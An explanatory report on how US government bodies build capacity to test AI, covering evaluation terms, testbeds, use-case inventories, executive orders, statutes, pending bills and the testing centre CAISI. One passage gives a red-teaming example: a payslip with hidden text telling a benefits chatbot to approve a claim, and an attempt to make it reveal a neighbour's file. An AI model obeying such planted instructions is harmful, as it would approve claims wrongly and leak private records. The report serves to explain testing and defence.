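# How governments build the capacity to evaluate AI: mandates, testing bodies, testbeds and inventories

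## What governments are trying to build

A government's capacity to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the test methods, secure computers, confidential data, records and trained staff it needs to find out for itself what an AI system does and how it fails. Governments have been ordering and paying for this capacity since 2019. The United States has the longest record of such orders. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, counted 94 government-wide AI requirements as of July 2025 in *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025), though only some concern testing. Eight other countries and the European Union work with the United States in a network of testing bodies, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published a common guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large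 Language Models*, in July 2026.

### The vocabulary of testing

Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot to handle housing benefit claims. A claimant types in the facts, and the chatbot asks for missing papers and recommends approving or rejecting the claim. Real governments are close to building such systems. On 29 September 2026 President Trump unveiled America.gov, a site where people can ask about federal services in plain language. It runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and passport renewal and Medicare enrolment are due to follow, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*.

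An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model or system can do, how reliably it does it, or how it fails. The ministry's evaluation has to start from a question narrow enough to answer, such as how often the chatbot turns away people who are entitled to money. The International Network advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything, because the definition limits what they can claim from the results. The ministry can test the model, which is the trained component that turns a prompt into an answer, or the system, which is the model together with the ministry's instructions, the rulebook it can search, the web form and the official who checks the recommendation. The choice matters because a model can do well while the system fails, for instance when the form cuts off long answers.

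A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare models. The ministry could take a thousand old claims whose correct outcome it knows, run several models on them and count the matches. This costs little and is easy to repeat. But old files are tidier than the claims people bring in person, so a good score may not carry over. NIST, the US measurement agency, acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that such tests cannot meet every evaluation objective, and recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. Terms vary: the International Network's guide uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others call that a benchmark and keep "evaluation" for the whole exercise. The wider sense suits policy better, since the ministry must defend the whole exercise and not just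 the score.

A testbed is a controlled environment of computers, data and software in which evaluators can test AI systems repeatedly. For the ministry, it might be a copy of the benefits system filled with invented claimants, where a wrong refusal harms no real claimant and staff can rerun every test after each software update. If the ministry also keeps its test claims away from all developers, those claims are called sequestered or blind data, because developers cannot have trained their models on them. NIST opened such a testbed, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. Outside organisations supply unpublished datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the models on the datasets. At the launch, NIST (2026) listed the first three tasks, which involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

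Red-teaming is testing by people who deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. A red-teamer at the ministry might upload a payslip with a hidden line of text telling the chatbot to approve the claim, or try to get it to reveal a neighbour's file. The word comes from security, where it means imitating an attacker, but officials have used it more broadly. In *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI used "AI red-teaming" for any structured testing for flaws, whether or not the testers act as attackers. So when a developer reports that it has red-teamed a model, readers still need to find out what the testers did.

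Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability. If the ministry gives the chatbot only two lines of instructions, it might get 60 per cent of the claims right. Clearer instructions, access to the rulebook or more time to reason might raise that to 85 per cent, which would mean the first score reflected the instructions more than the model. But if staff keep adjusting the instructions on the same claims that produce the final score, the score will overstate the chatbot's ability. The International Network counts this among the most common and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. The right amount of elicitation depends on the purpose of the test. The ministry wants to know how the chatbot performs in the set-up its claimants will meet, while someone testing whether a model could help to build a weapon wants to know the most it can do, since a determined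 attacker will try to find that out.

### Testing for danger and testing for use

Those two testers use the same terms and often appear in the same press release, but they do different jobs. One job is to find out whether frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, endanger the public. In the United States this falls largely to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which sits inside NIST. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's remit as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main examples. A high score on such a test is a bad result because it indicates a more dangerous capability. The test is relevant whether or not any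 public office will ever buy the model.

The other job is to find out whether a system that government buys or builds is good enough for the work. In the US, the governing text is memorandum M-25-21, in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) directs agencies to apply minimum risk practices to "high-impact AI", meaning federal uses that affect people's rights or safety. The National Law Review lists the practices: testing before deployment, impact assessments before and during use, human oversight, a route of appeal, and pausing or ending any use that falls short. Because the label applies to the use, a chatbot would probably count as high-impact when it recommends who gets housing benefit, but not when the same model drafts the ministry's newsletter. NIST has also begun to offer help with this kind of testing. Its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*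 (2026) sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own goals.

America.gov shows how easily people can confuse testing a model for security risks with testing whether it serves the public well. The site runs on models from Google DeepMind and xAI, which both signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing whether a version of Gemini helps hackers would not show whether it explains Medicare enrolment correctly, and vice versa. But the two kinds of testing do overlap. A chatbot that strangers can hijack is both a security problem and a poor source of advice on benefits, and CAISI's remit includes backdoors in foreign systems, which any public buyer would want to know about.

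### Lists of uses and lists of models

A government needs to know what AI its agencies use before it can test it, and it can keep two kinds of list. One is a use-case inventory, a published list of the purposes for which agencies use AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required agencies to list uses in preparation, on trial, in operation and retired, including AI built into other products and AI developed by outside firms. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies were exempt. The ministry's entry would list the housing-benefit chatbot, its purpose and its status as a pilot.

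A model register lists the AI models themselves, with details such as developer and version. One model may underlie forty inventory entries, and a supplier may replace the model used by a chatbot while the chatbot's inventory entry stays the same.

Neither list is an evaluation, because neither requires anyone to observe how a system behaves. An entry marked "tested" shows only that an official marked it that way. GAO also reported in 2023 that some agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Still, the lists help evaluators decide where to look. With an inventory, the ministry can pick out the chatbot that decides claims ahead of the one that books meeting rooms. When someone finds a flaw in a model, the ministry can use a register to identify the affected version, but it also needs a record of where that version is used to know which services to check.

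### Why not leave it to the developers?

The large developers already test their models, and they know them better than any official does. The usual argument for independent testing is that sellers should not mark their own work. Chris Fall, CAISI's director, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI, in a statement that appeared in MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, though the head of a testing centre has an interest in that view. Independent testers can also keep test questions hidden from the developer, which a developer testing its own model cannot do even if it acts in good faith. NIST (2026), in its road map for AITE, lists using unreleased data as one of the programme's purposes, along with serving as a neutral host.

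Independence is a reason to use outside testers, but they need not be civil servants. A university or private auditor could also keep test questions secret, and the International Network wrote its guide for third-party evaluators of all kinds.

Classified knowledge is a better reason for the state to do the testing. A tester must know the correct answer to judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent or a warhead is dangerous, and the correct answer is often a state secret. The Department of Energy, which has long experience with nuclear matters, is developing adversarial tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for cyber threats to the power grid, according to its *What is Super Intelligence?*. A developer whose staff held clearances could build some of these tests, but it would still need the government's permission to use the secrets.

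Governments can also compare models from different firms. Each developer chooses its own prompts, settings and scoring, so two published scores on the same benchmark may differ for reasons unrelated to the models. A single tester can score every model the same way. It can also test models from firms that would never volunteer them. For example, CAISI was able to assess GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, because Z.ai lets anyone download the model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

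Governments have limited resources for this work. AITE began with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST says how fast it grows will depend on capacity and on how many outsiders take part. The International Network acknowledges that evaluators will often be short of resources but doesn't specify which steps they should drop first. Besides needing money, governments must compete with developers for the people who can run these tests well.

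Industry and the White House worry more about delay. Under a draft of the June 2026 order on frontier models, the government would have asked developers for 90 days of access before release. Under the final text, it asks for about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had scrapped an earlier version, saying it "could have been a blocker" to innovation, according to CIO Dive. Delay is some reason for concern even for people who care mainly about safety, because those who repair software flaws must also wait for models that can find them.

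Wasteful duplication is harder to identify. Developers run their own cyber tests, and CAISI, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency all have some part in cyber testing, so a firm could well face much the same questions several times. But repeating a measurement can show that the first was wrong, so it is wasteful mainly when testers don't share their methods or results.

Public testers may also be behind. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Nitansha Bansal put the gap between the announcement of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, and a unified US response at roughly two months. That delay suggests slow coordination more than weak testing. But weak testing would do more damage, because an evaluator who fails to draw out what a model can do will report on a government's behalf that it is safe.

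On balance, the case for governments building their own capacity to evaluate AI is strongest where tests depend on secret information. The case is also strong where government is the customer, because only the ministry using a chatbot knows its own rules and claimants, and it is accountable for refused claims no matter who built the chatbot. Governments have less of an advantage in measuring general ability, where much depends on whether they can keep up with AI development.

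### Instruments and agencies

Governments can create this capacity by several legal routes, which differ mainly in how long they last and whom they bind:

- A statute is a law that the legislature passes, and it stands until the legislature changes it or a court strikes it down.
- An appropriation is a law that gives an agency money to spend; without one, a new testing duty competes with everything else in the agency's budget.
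- An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch, which needs no vote in Congress and which the next president can revoke.
- An OMB memorandum is an instruction from the White House budget office telling agencies how to carry out a law or an order.
- A voluntary agreement is a bargain between an agency and a company, for example on access to an unreleased model, and it reaches only companies willing to sign.

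Weaker policy instruments sometimes outlast ones that look stronger. Biden's 2023 order contained more than a hundred requirements, but Trump rescinded it less than fifteen months later. OMB also replaced the Biden-era memorandum on agencies' use of AI, but kept minimum risk practices in the new one. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both memoranda to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

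Seven US bodies do most of the work:

- NIST develops measurement methods and voluntary guidelines, and has tested systems of this general kind since it began evaluating automated fingerprint matching in the late 1960s, according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation*.
- CAISI, within NIST, is industry's main point of contact for testing and leads the unclassified evaluations of frontier models.
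- The Department of Energy builds testbeds and tests for weapons-related and power-grid threats.
- The National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and the security of secret systems, is to use a secret benchmark to decide which new models count as frontier models under the June 2026 order, as heise online reported in *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.
- OMB writes the rules for agencies' own use of AI and collects their inventories.
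- The General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, runs an AI Center of Excellence and helps agencies to share what they know about buying AI.
- GAO audits the agencies and reports to Congress on whether they met their obligations.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they had written "artificial intelligence" or "AI" (the text is reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). "Superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, but the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI. It leaves statutes alone and does not require agencies to alter old regulations or contracts. NIST now lists the fingerprint matchers of the 1960s under super intelligence in its account of its own history. Agencies have mostly complied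 but still mix the two terms, sometimes on one page (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so anyone searching for a federal testing programme should try both terms.

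## Writing the mandate in orders and laws

The American mandate to test AI has built up over seven years in executive orders, OMB memoranda and statutes. Four duties recur in these documents: developing test tools (methods, guidelines and benchmarks), building testbeds, keeping inventories of the AI that agencies use, and hiring and training staff. Presidents and Congress have added to these duties, dropped parts of them and moved them between agencies.

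### The first orders and laws, 2019 to 2022

President Trump's Executive Order 13859 of February 2019 launched the American AI Initiative, which promoted investment in AI research and coordinated it across agencies. The order addressed testing only by requiring NIST to write a plan for federal work on technical standards and related tools, and it did not require anyone to test or list AI systems.

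Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed on 3 December 2020, introduced inventories by requiring agencies to list their uses of AI every year. It also set common principles for the AI that agencies design, buy and use. The government's personnel office had to work out whether its rotation programmes could bring more people with AI expertise into agencies.

Within a month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act as part of a December 2020 spending law. The act requires OMB to issue guidance on how agencies acquire and use AI and to update it every two years, a duty that GAO says ends in April 2037. It also gave a legal basis to the AI Center of Excellence, which had opened in autumn 2019. The National AI Initiative Act followed on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence act and added testbeds to these mandates. It requires the president to support AI research until January 2031 through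 grants, testbeds and access to data and computing. It also gave NIST standing authority to work on AI measurement. The text at GovInfo covers safety and robustness, including verification and validation, as well as auditing mechanisms.

Congress passed three more laws in 2022. One, the CHIPS and Science Act, is mainly about semiconductors but also directed NIST to expand its AI capabilities, including "scientific staff and research infrastructure", as quoted by CounselStack. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, also lists testbeds among the act's subjects, but the act allows NIST to act on these without requiring it to. Another, the AI Training Act, required OMB to provide yearly AI training for staff involved in federal purchasing, including people who test and evaluate systems.

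In December 2022 the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2023, put inventories into statute. OMB must require agencies to prepare and maintain them, share them with one another and publish them as far as the law and secrecy rules allow. The duty lasts five years from February 2023, so it expires in early 2028 unless Congress renews it.

### Order 14110 and its 270 days

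On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It was the first order to set firm deadlines for building tools to test AI. Section 4.1 gave two departments 270 days each, until 26 July 2024.

Section 4.1(a) of the order directed the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST, to start work on "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", especially harmful ones such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also called for guidelines that would let developers red-team their own models. That work had to include "developing and helping to ensure the availability of testing environments, such as testbeds". The wording is loose enough that NIST could arguably have complied by helping to keep another agency's testbed open, and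 the order set no number, size or budget for testbeds.

Section 4.1(b) was more specific. It required the Energy Secretary to "develop and, to the extent permitted by law and available appropriations, implement" a plan for the department's "AI model evaluation tools and AI testbeds". The qualifier applied only to implementation, so the department had to produce a plan even if it lacked the money or legal authority to carry it out. The tools had to be "capable of assessing near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", so they had to work on models somewhat better than any that then existed. At a minimum, they had to cover outputs that might pose nuclear, proliferation, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. The department also had to develop guardrails against those threats and use existing solutions where it could.

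The order defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing", but it did not resolve how the Department of Energy could be transparent about some of what it had to test. Publishing its questions about warheads, for example, would reveal some of the information the department is protecting.

Section 4.2 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of red-team tests to the government. Once NIST had written its guidance, those tests had to follow it. Until the Commerce Department chose better criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

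Biden's order built on the existing inventories. Section 10.1(e) directed OMB to issue yearly instructions for them under the Advancing American AI Act and to expand what agencies reported about managing risk. The order's staffing duties were new and much larger. It called for a "national surge in AI talent", set up a task force to speed up and track hiring, and required a progress report to the president within 180 days. Each agency also had to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days of OMB's guidance.

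### From guidance to revocation, 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, OMB issued its guidance, memorandum M-24-10. It introduced the chief AI officers and minimum risk practices that section 10.1 had called for, including continuous monitoring and evaluation of AI already in use. The order had also called for OMB recommendations on the "independent evaluation of vendors' claims", so agencies were to check what suppliers told them as well as the software itself.

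M-24-10 did not cover national security systems. Biden addressed those in a national security memorandum in October 2024, which Order 14110 had called for. The memorandum made CAISI the main contact for developers who wanted their models tested voluntarily. It assigned classified testing for cyber threats to the National Security Agency (NSA) and for nuclear threats to the Energy Department. This was the first clear division of frontier testing between a civilian centre and agencies that hold classified information.

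On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked Order 14110 through Order 14148. The duties under Order 14110 ended at once. Three days later, Order 14179 called for an AI action plan and revised versions of OMB's memoranda. It also directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, including existing guidelines and tools, and to undo whatever conflicted with the new policy.

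OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, that April. The memo merged M-24-10's two categories, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, into one, "high-impact" AI, and dropped the separate duty to look for and correct algorithmic discrimination. It kept the chief AI officers and renewed their interagency council for five years. One of the council's purposes is to carry out the principles in Order 13960, which Trump signed in his first term.

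The passage on building an "evaluations ecosystem" in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 overlaps considerably with section 4.1 of Order 14110. It recommends that NIST, including CAISI, publish guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, that CAISI hold meetings at least twice a year on how to build evaluations, and that the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation invest in testbeds. Elsewhere the plan recommends that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers. These are recommendations without deadlines, whereas Order 14110 required a named secretary to deliver by a set date.

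In the same month Trump issued Order 14319, which requires agencies to make sure that the large language models they buy meet two "unbiased AI principles", on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Vendors may show that they comply by disclosing a model's instructions, specifications or evaluations, and need not hand over its weights. An agency that doesn't want to rely on the vendor's claims about a model's neutrality needs a way to measure it.

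The Genesis Mission order of November 2025 gave the Energy Department new deadlines, this time for building a platform to speed up science with AI. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the department had 90 days to identify available computing, 120 to identify initial data and models, and 240 to review its robotic laboratories. The White House text also required it to seek to demonstrate a working platform on at least one scientific problem within 270 days, subject to available funding. The earlier section 4.1(b) had the same deadline and funding condition. The platform's computers and datasets could support a testbed, but none of the four deadlines requires one.

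### Order 14409, section by section

Trump signed Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. In April, Anthropic had previewed Mythos, which the company said had found thousands of software vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is short and almost entirely about cyber security.

Section 1 sets out the policy, which is to work with industry and avoid "overly burdensome regulation". Section 2 concerns the defence of computer networks, and all but one of its deadlines were 30 days, which ran out on 2 July:

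- The committee responsible for national security systems and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) had to give priority to the cyber defence of their systems.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had to issue directives for civilian agencies. It also had to make defensive tools easier to get, including covered frontier models where appropriate, for users as small as rural hospitals and community banks.
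- The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.
- OMB had to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for AI that detects vulnerabilities.
- The personnel office had 60 days to expand a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, which is the order's only staffing duty.

The testing mandate, in Section 3, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They were to use it to set the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the due date as 1 August 2026. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Developers and researchers see the assessments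 only "as appropriate".

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model qualifies. Developers can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The public launch may come after that limited release.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from reading such a power into section 3, but it would not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law or a president from claiming the power under another statute.

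Section 4 makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 makes the whole order subject to available appropriations. It also gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so an agency that misses a deadline answers to the White House rather than a judge.

Under Order 14110 in 2023, NIST led the work on guidelines and benchmarks, and the Department of Energy was responsible for weapons-related threats. Under the 2026 order, the agencies in charge of the main new benchmark need only consult NIST. Order 14110 also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and any developer could work out whether a training run would exceed it. The 2026 order instead uses a capability threshold, which the NSA sets and only people with clearance can know. Capability is the better measure of danger, because a model can be dangerous without being large, but outsiders cannot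 judge whether a classified threshold is set sensibly. The 2026 order does not mention testbeds or inventories, so any work on them rests on older legal instruments.

### The renaming and the Accord

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), the renaming order of 29 September, leaves all four duties unchanged for now. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the order also requires the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence". The proposal must assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or supersede the statutory definition of AI. If Congress adopted a new definition, it could change the reach of every law that uses the old one, including NIST's.

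On the same day, technology executives signed a separate Accord with the president (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The Accord consists of voluntary commitments by companies, including some on outside auditors, so it belongs with the agreements rather than the orders. In early October, Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Choosing an intelligence official to lead it fits the gradual shift of frontier testing towards the security agencies.

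### Did statutes protect the duties?

GAO's count of 94 requirements gives some support to the view that duties outlive a change of president only if they are in a statute. GAO drew the requirements from five laws, six executive orders and three OMB documents, and included only those that were still current and applied across government. Trump issued all six orders, while Biden signed three of the five laws. So by July 2025, Biden's AI policy survived in GAO's list only where Congress had enacted it. The 15 duties GAO lists for OMB also fit this pattern, with nine from statutes, five from OMB memoranda and one from an executive order.

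Inventories are the best single example of a mandate lasting because it was put into law, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Trump's Order 13960 first required them, Congress put them into law two years later, and Biden's revised instructions cited that law. Agencies went on reporting after Order 14110 was revoked. They would probably have had to keep inventories in 2025 even without the law, because Order 13960 was Trump's own and no president had revoked it.

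Staffing allows a fairer comparison between a law and an order, since the same president signed both. The AI Training Act of 2022 still requires OMB to provide training every year. The talent task force of 2023 existed only under Order 14110, and it is missing from GAO's 2025 list of the groups that oversee federal AI.

The kind of statute also matters. The reporting duty on companies rested on the Defense Production Act, which allowed a president to demand the reports but did not require it, so the next president could stop, and the duty disappeared. Presidents lose that choice only when the law itself imposes the duty.

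Some mandates set by executive order do survive a change of president. Orders 13859 and 13960 stayed in force when Biden took office in 2021, and Order 14110 later cited Order 13960. Both orders survived two changes of president because neither new administration chose to revoke them. The role of chief AI officer began under Order 14110, and the administration that revoked that order kept the role through a memorandum.

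CAISI fits the rule least well. No statute created it, and section 4.1 of Order 14110 gave its tasks to NIST's director without mentioning a centre. Yet it has continued under three names and two presidents, and Roll Call (2026) reports that Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026. It may have survived partly because NIST already had legal authority for this kind of work, so the centre did not depend on the order. The new administration also wanted CAISI's capabilities, once it had shifted the emphasis from safety towards security and competition with China.

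Testbeds fall somewhere in between. The duties in section 4.1 lapsed, yet NIST opened a testbed in July 2026 and the Energy Department still develops tests for weapons-related threats. The laws of 2021 and 2022 support and permit such work without requiring anyone to build anything specific, so the agencies were free to continue or stop.

Agencies can also fail to carry out a statute. At the end of 2023, three years after the AI in Government Act, GAO found that OMB had not issued the guidance the act required. OMB published it as M-24-10 in March 2024, the month it was due under Order 14110. The order got OMB to carry out the statute, but the statute still requires OMB to keep renewing the guidance now that the order is no longer in force.

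The rule therefore holds fairly well for legal obligations but poorly for the work actually done. One revocation is weak evidence, especially since the president who revoked Biden's order had started several of the duties himself.

| Duty | Began with | Does a statute require it? | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-case inventories | Order 13960 (2020) | Yes, until early 2028 | Continued |
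| OMB guidance on agencies' AI | AI in Government Act (2020) | Yes, until 2037 | Reissued as M-25-21 |
| AI training for purchasing staff | AI Training Act (2022) | Yes | Still required |
| Chief AI officers | Order 14110 (2023) | No | Kept by M-25-21 |
| Talent task force | Order 14110 (2023) | No | Ended |
| NIST guidelines and benchmarks for harmful capabilities | Order 14110 (2023) | No, but NIST has authority for the work | Duty ended, work continued |
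| NIST testing environments | Order 14110 (2023) | No, but the 2022 act permits them | Duty ended, a new testbed opened in 2026 |
| Energy Department evaluation tools and testbeds | Order 14110 (2023) | No | Duty ended, work continued |
| Company reports on red-team results | Order 14110 (2023) | No, but the Defense Production Act permitted them | Ended |
| Classified cyber benchmarking | Order 14409 (2026) | No | Imposed June 2026 |

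### The bills to make the mandate permanent

Several proposals in Congress would give CAISI and the testbeds a firmer basis. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), S. 3952, on 26 February. It would establish CAISI within NIST by law, to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways of assessing AI. It would also require NIST and the Energy Department to set up a joint testbed programme within a year of enactment, which current law permits but does not require.

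Under the bill, NIST and Energy would have to write automated, reproducible tests for that programme where practicable, including versions that need little computing power. They would give priority to security vulnerabilities, use classified testbeds at the national laboratories if necessary, and offer developers a voluntary test of their foundation models (broadly trained models that others can adapt). After three years they would have to evaluate whether the programme had worked, and after seven it would end. NIST would normally have to reimburse Energy for the use of its computers and experts. The centre would gain no new enforcement power, and developers could keep confidential material out of public view.

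Much of this language closely follows Biden's Order 14110. The bill uses the order's definition of a testbed with two small additions, and it keeps nearly the same list of threats and the preference for existing solutions. Other parts, such as the twice-yearly meetings on building evaluations, follow Trump's Action Plan, and the Office of Senator Young (2026) says that the bill reflects the plan's priorities. The two administrations disagreed much less about the equipment for testing AI safety than about AI safety itself.

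The main rival bill is H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) describes a centre closer to what CAISI is today. The centre would have to evaluate systems that have security implications, from both American and adversary developers, and set up a process for voluntary agreements on classified or unclassified tests. Its director would take part in any White House process on AI policy, which would make it harder to reduce NIST to the role it has in Order 14409. Publication would be optional, and no government could use a company's disclosures to regulate the activity concerned.

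H.R. 9363 contains no testbed programme. It would give the centre, which has existed since 2023, its first statute. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but the whole section would expire five years after enactment. NIST could probably continue the work under its general authority after that, so the centre would lose its statutory protection but would not necessarily close.

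The House Science Committee amended H.R. 9363 and approved it by 29 votes to none in June 2026. S. 3952 is still in the Senate committee, according to the bill tracker Modern Action, which last recorded an order for a star print (a corrected reprint). The U.S. House's *American Leadership in AI Act*, introduced in April, would also put CAISI into law. Obernolte has also published a broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), which opens with a title on governing frontier AI. The FRONTIER Act was waiting for a committee session in August when *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported an attempt to add to it.

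Unanimous committee votes are a weak guide to whether a bill will become law. In September 2024 the same House committee backed a bill to create an AI evaluation centre (Tech Policy Press) and a Department of Energy AI bill (Axios, 2024). Neither became law. The AI laws of 2020 and the inventory law of 2022 passed as parts of spending and defence acts that Congress was going to pass anyway.

That makes the defence act for 2027 the obvious bill to use. The House passed its version by 219 votes to 206 in July, but a vote to open debate in the Senate failed, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The technology provisions MeriTalk describes include a programme for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department, but none concerns CAISI. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper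 and Burke, 2026) still compared the House text with a Senate committee's draft.

The NSA's AI Security Center could be written into law before CAISI is. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* reports that the House intelligence committee has approved an authorisation bill that would do this and expand the Center. If that bill passed and the CAISI bills did not, only the classified side of frontier testing would have a permanent basis in law. All of these bills will lapse if they have not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

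## Choosing which body does the testing

Governments have assigned AI testing to five kinds of organisation: a measurement agency, a research institute inside a ministry, a regulator, a security agency, and a network of existing institutes. They differ in whether they can demand a model from its developer, how much secret information their staff may see, and how freely they can publish. The United States gave frontier testing to a measurement agency in 2023, then moved the most sensitive part to a security agency in 2026.

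### CAISI, a centre without powers

The Commerce Department created CAISI within NIST in November 2023, at President Biden's direction. The main reason for using NIST is that it is a measurement agency with no regulatory role. Developers take less risk in showing an unreleased model to an agency that cannot fine them, and NIST already employed people who knew how to design a fair test. But CAISI cannot require developers to provide a model. If a developer refuses, CAISI can test only what any customer could buy or download.

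Elizabeth Kelly, a former adviser in Biden's White House, became the first director of the AI Safety Institute in February 2024 and left a year later, soon after Trump took office. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick said at the time that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*), although the centre had never had the power to limit anyone.

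The centre stayed in NIST and continued testing, but its emphasis changed. According to NIST, its remit now includes opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty is awkward because foreigners are also supposed to trust the centre's measurements. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging the use of American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

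In April 2026 the centre gained and lost a director within days. Commerce had picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, but sources told Mitchell that the department chose someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding. MeriTalk relayed a Washington Post account that better explains the speed of his departure, in which the White House asked Burns to resign once it realised that he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

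The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although the department's April statement, as Mitchell quoted it, had not suggested this. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director only three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none on 8 November, when the Associated Press published *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which followed Trump's 29 September order on terminology.

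### TRAINS and the NIST AI Consortium

A small centre cannot employ experts on every threat, so CAISI borrows them. Inside government it does this through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it has chaired since the taskforce began in November 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members were:

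- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the department's digital and AI office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. Members lend staff and equipment, develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together, and are supposed to carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming.

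The public can see little of what the taskforce has produced. NIST's announcement, updated in May 2026, reports that membership has grown but lists no assessment or benchmark from the taskforce. There is some evidence that TRAINS has a role in testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let evaluators from across government join its tests through the taskforce, including tests in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but that total does not show how many involved TRAINS members.

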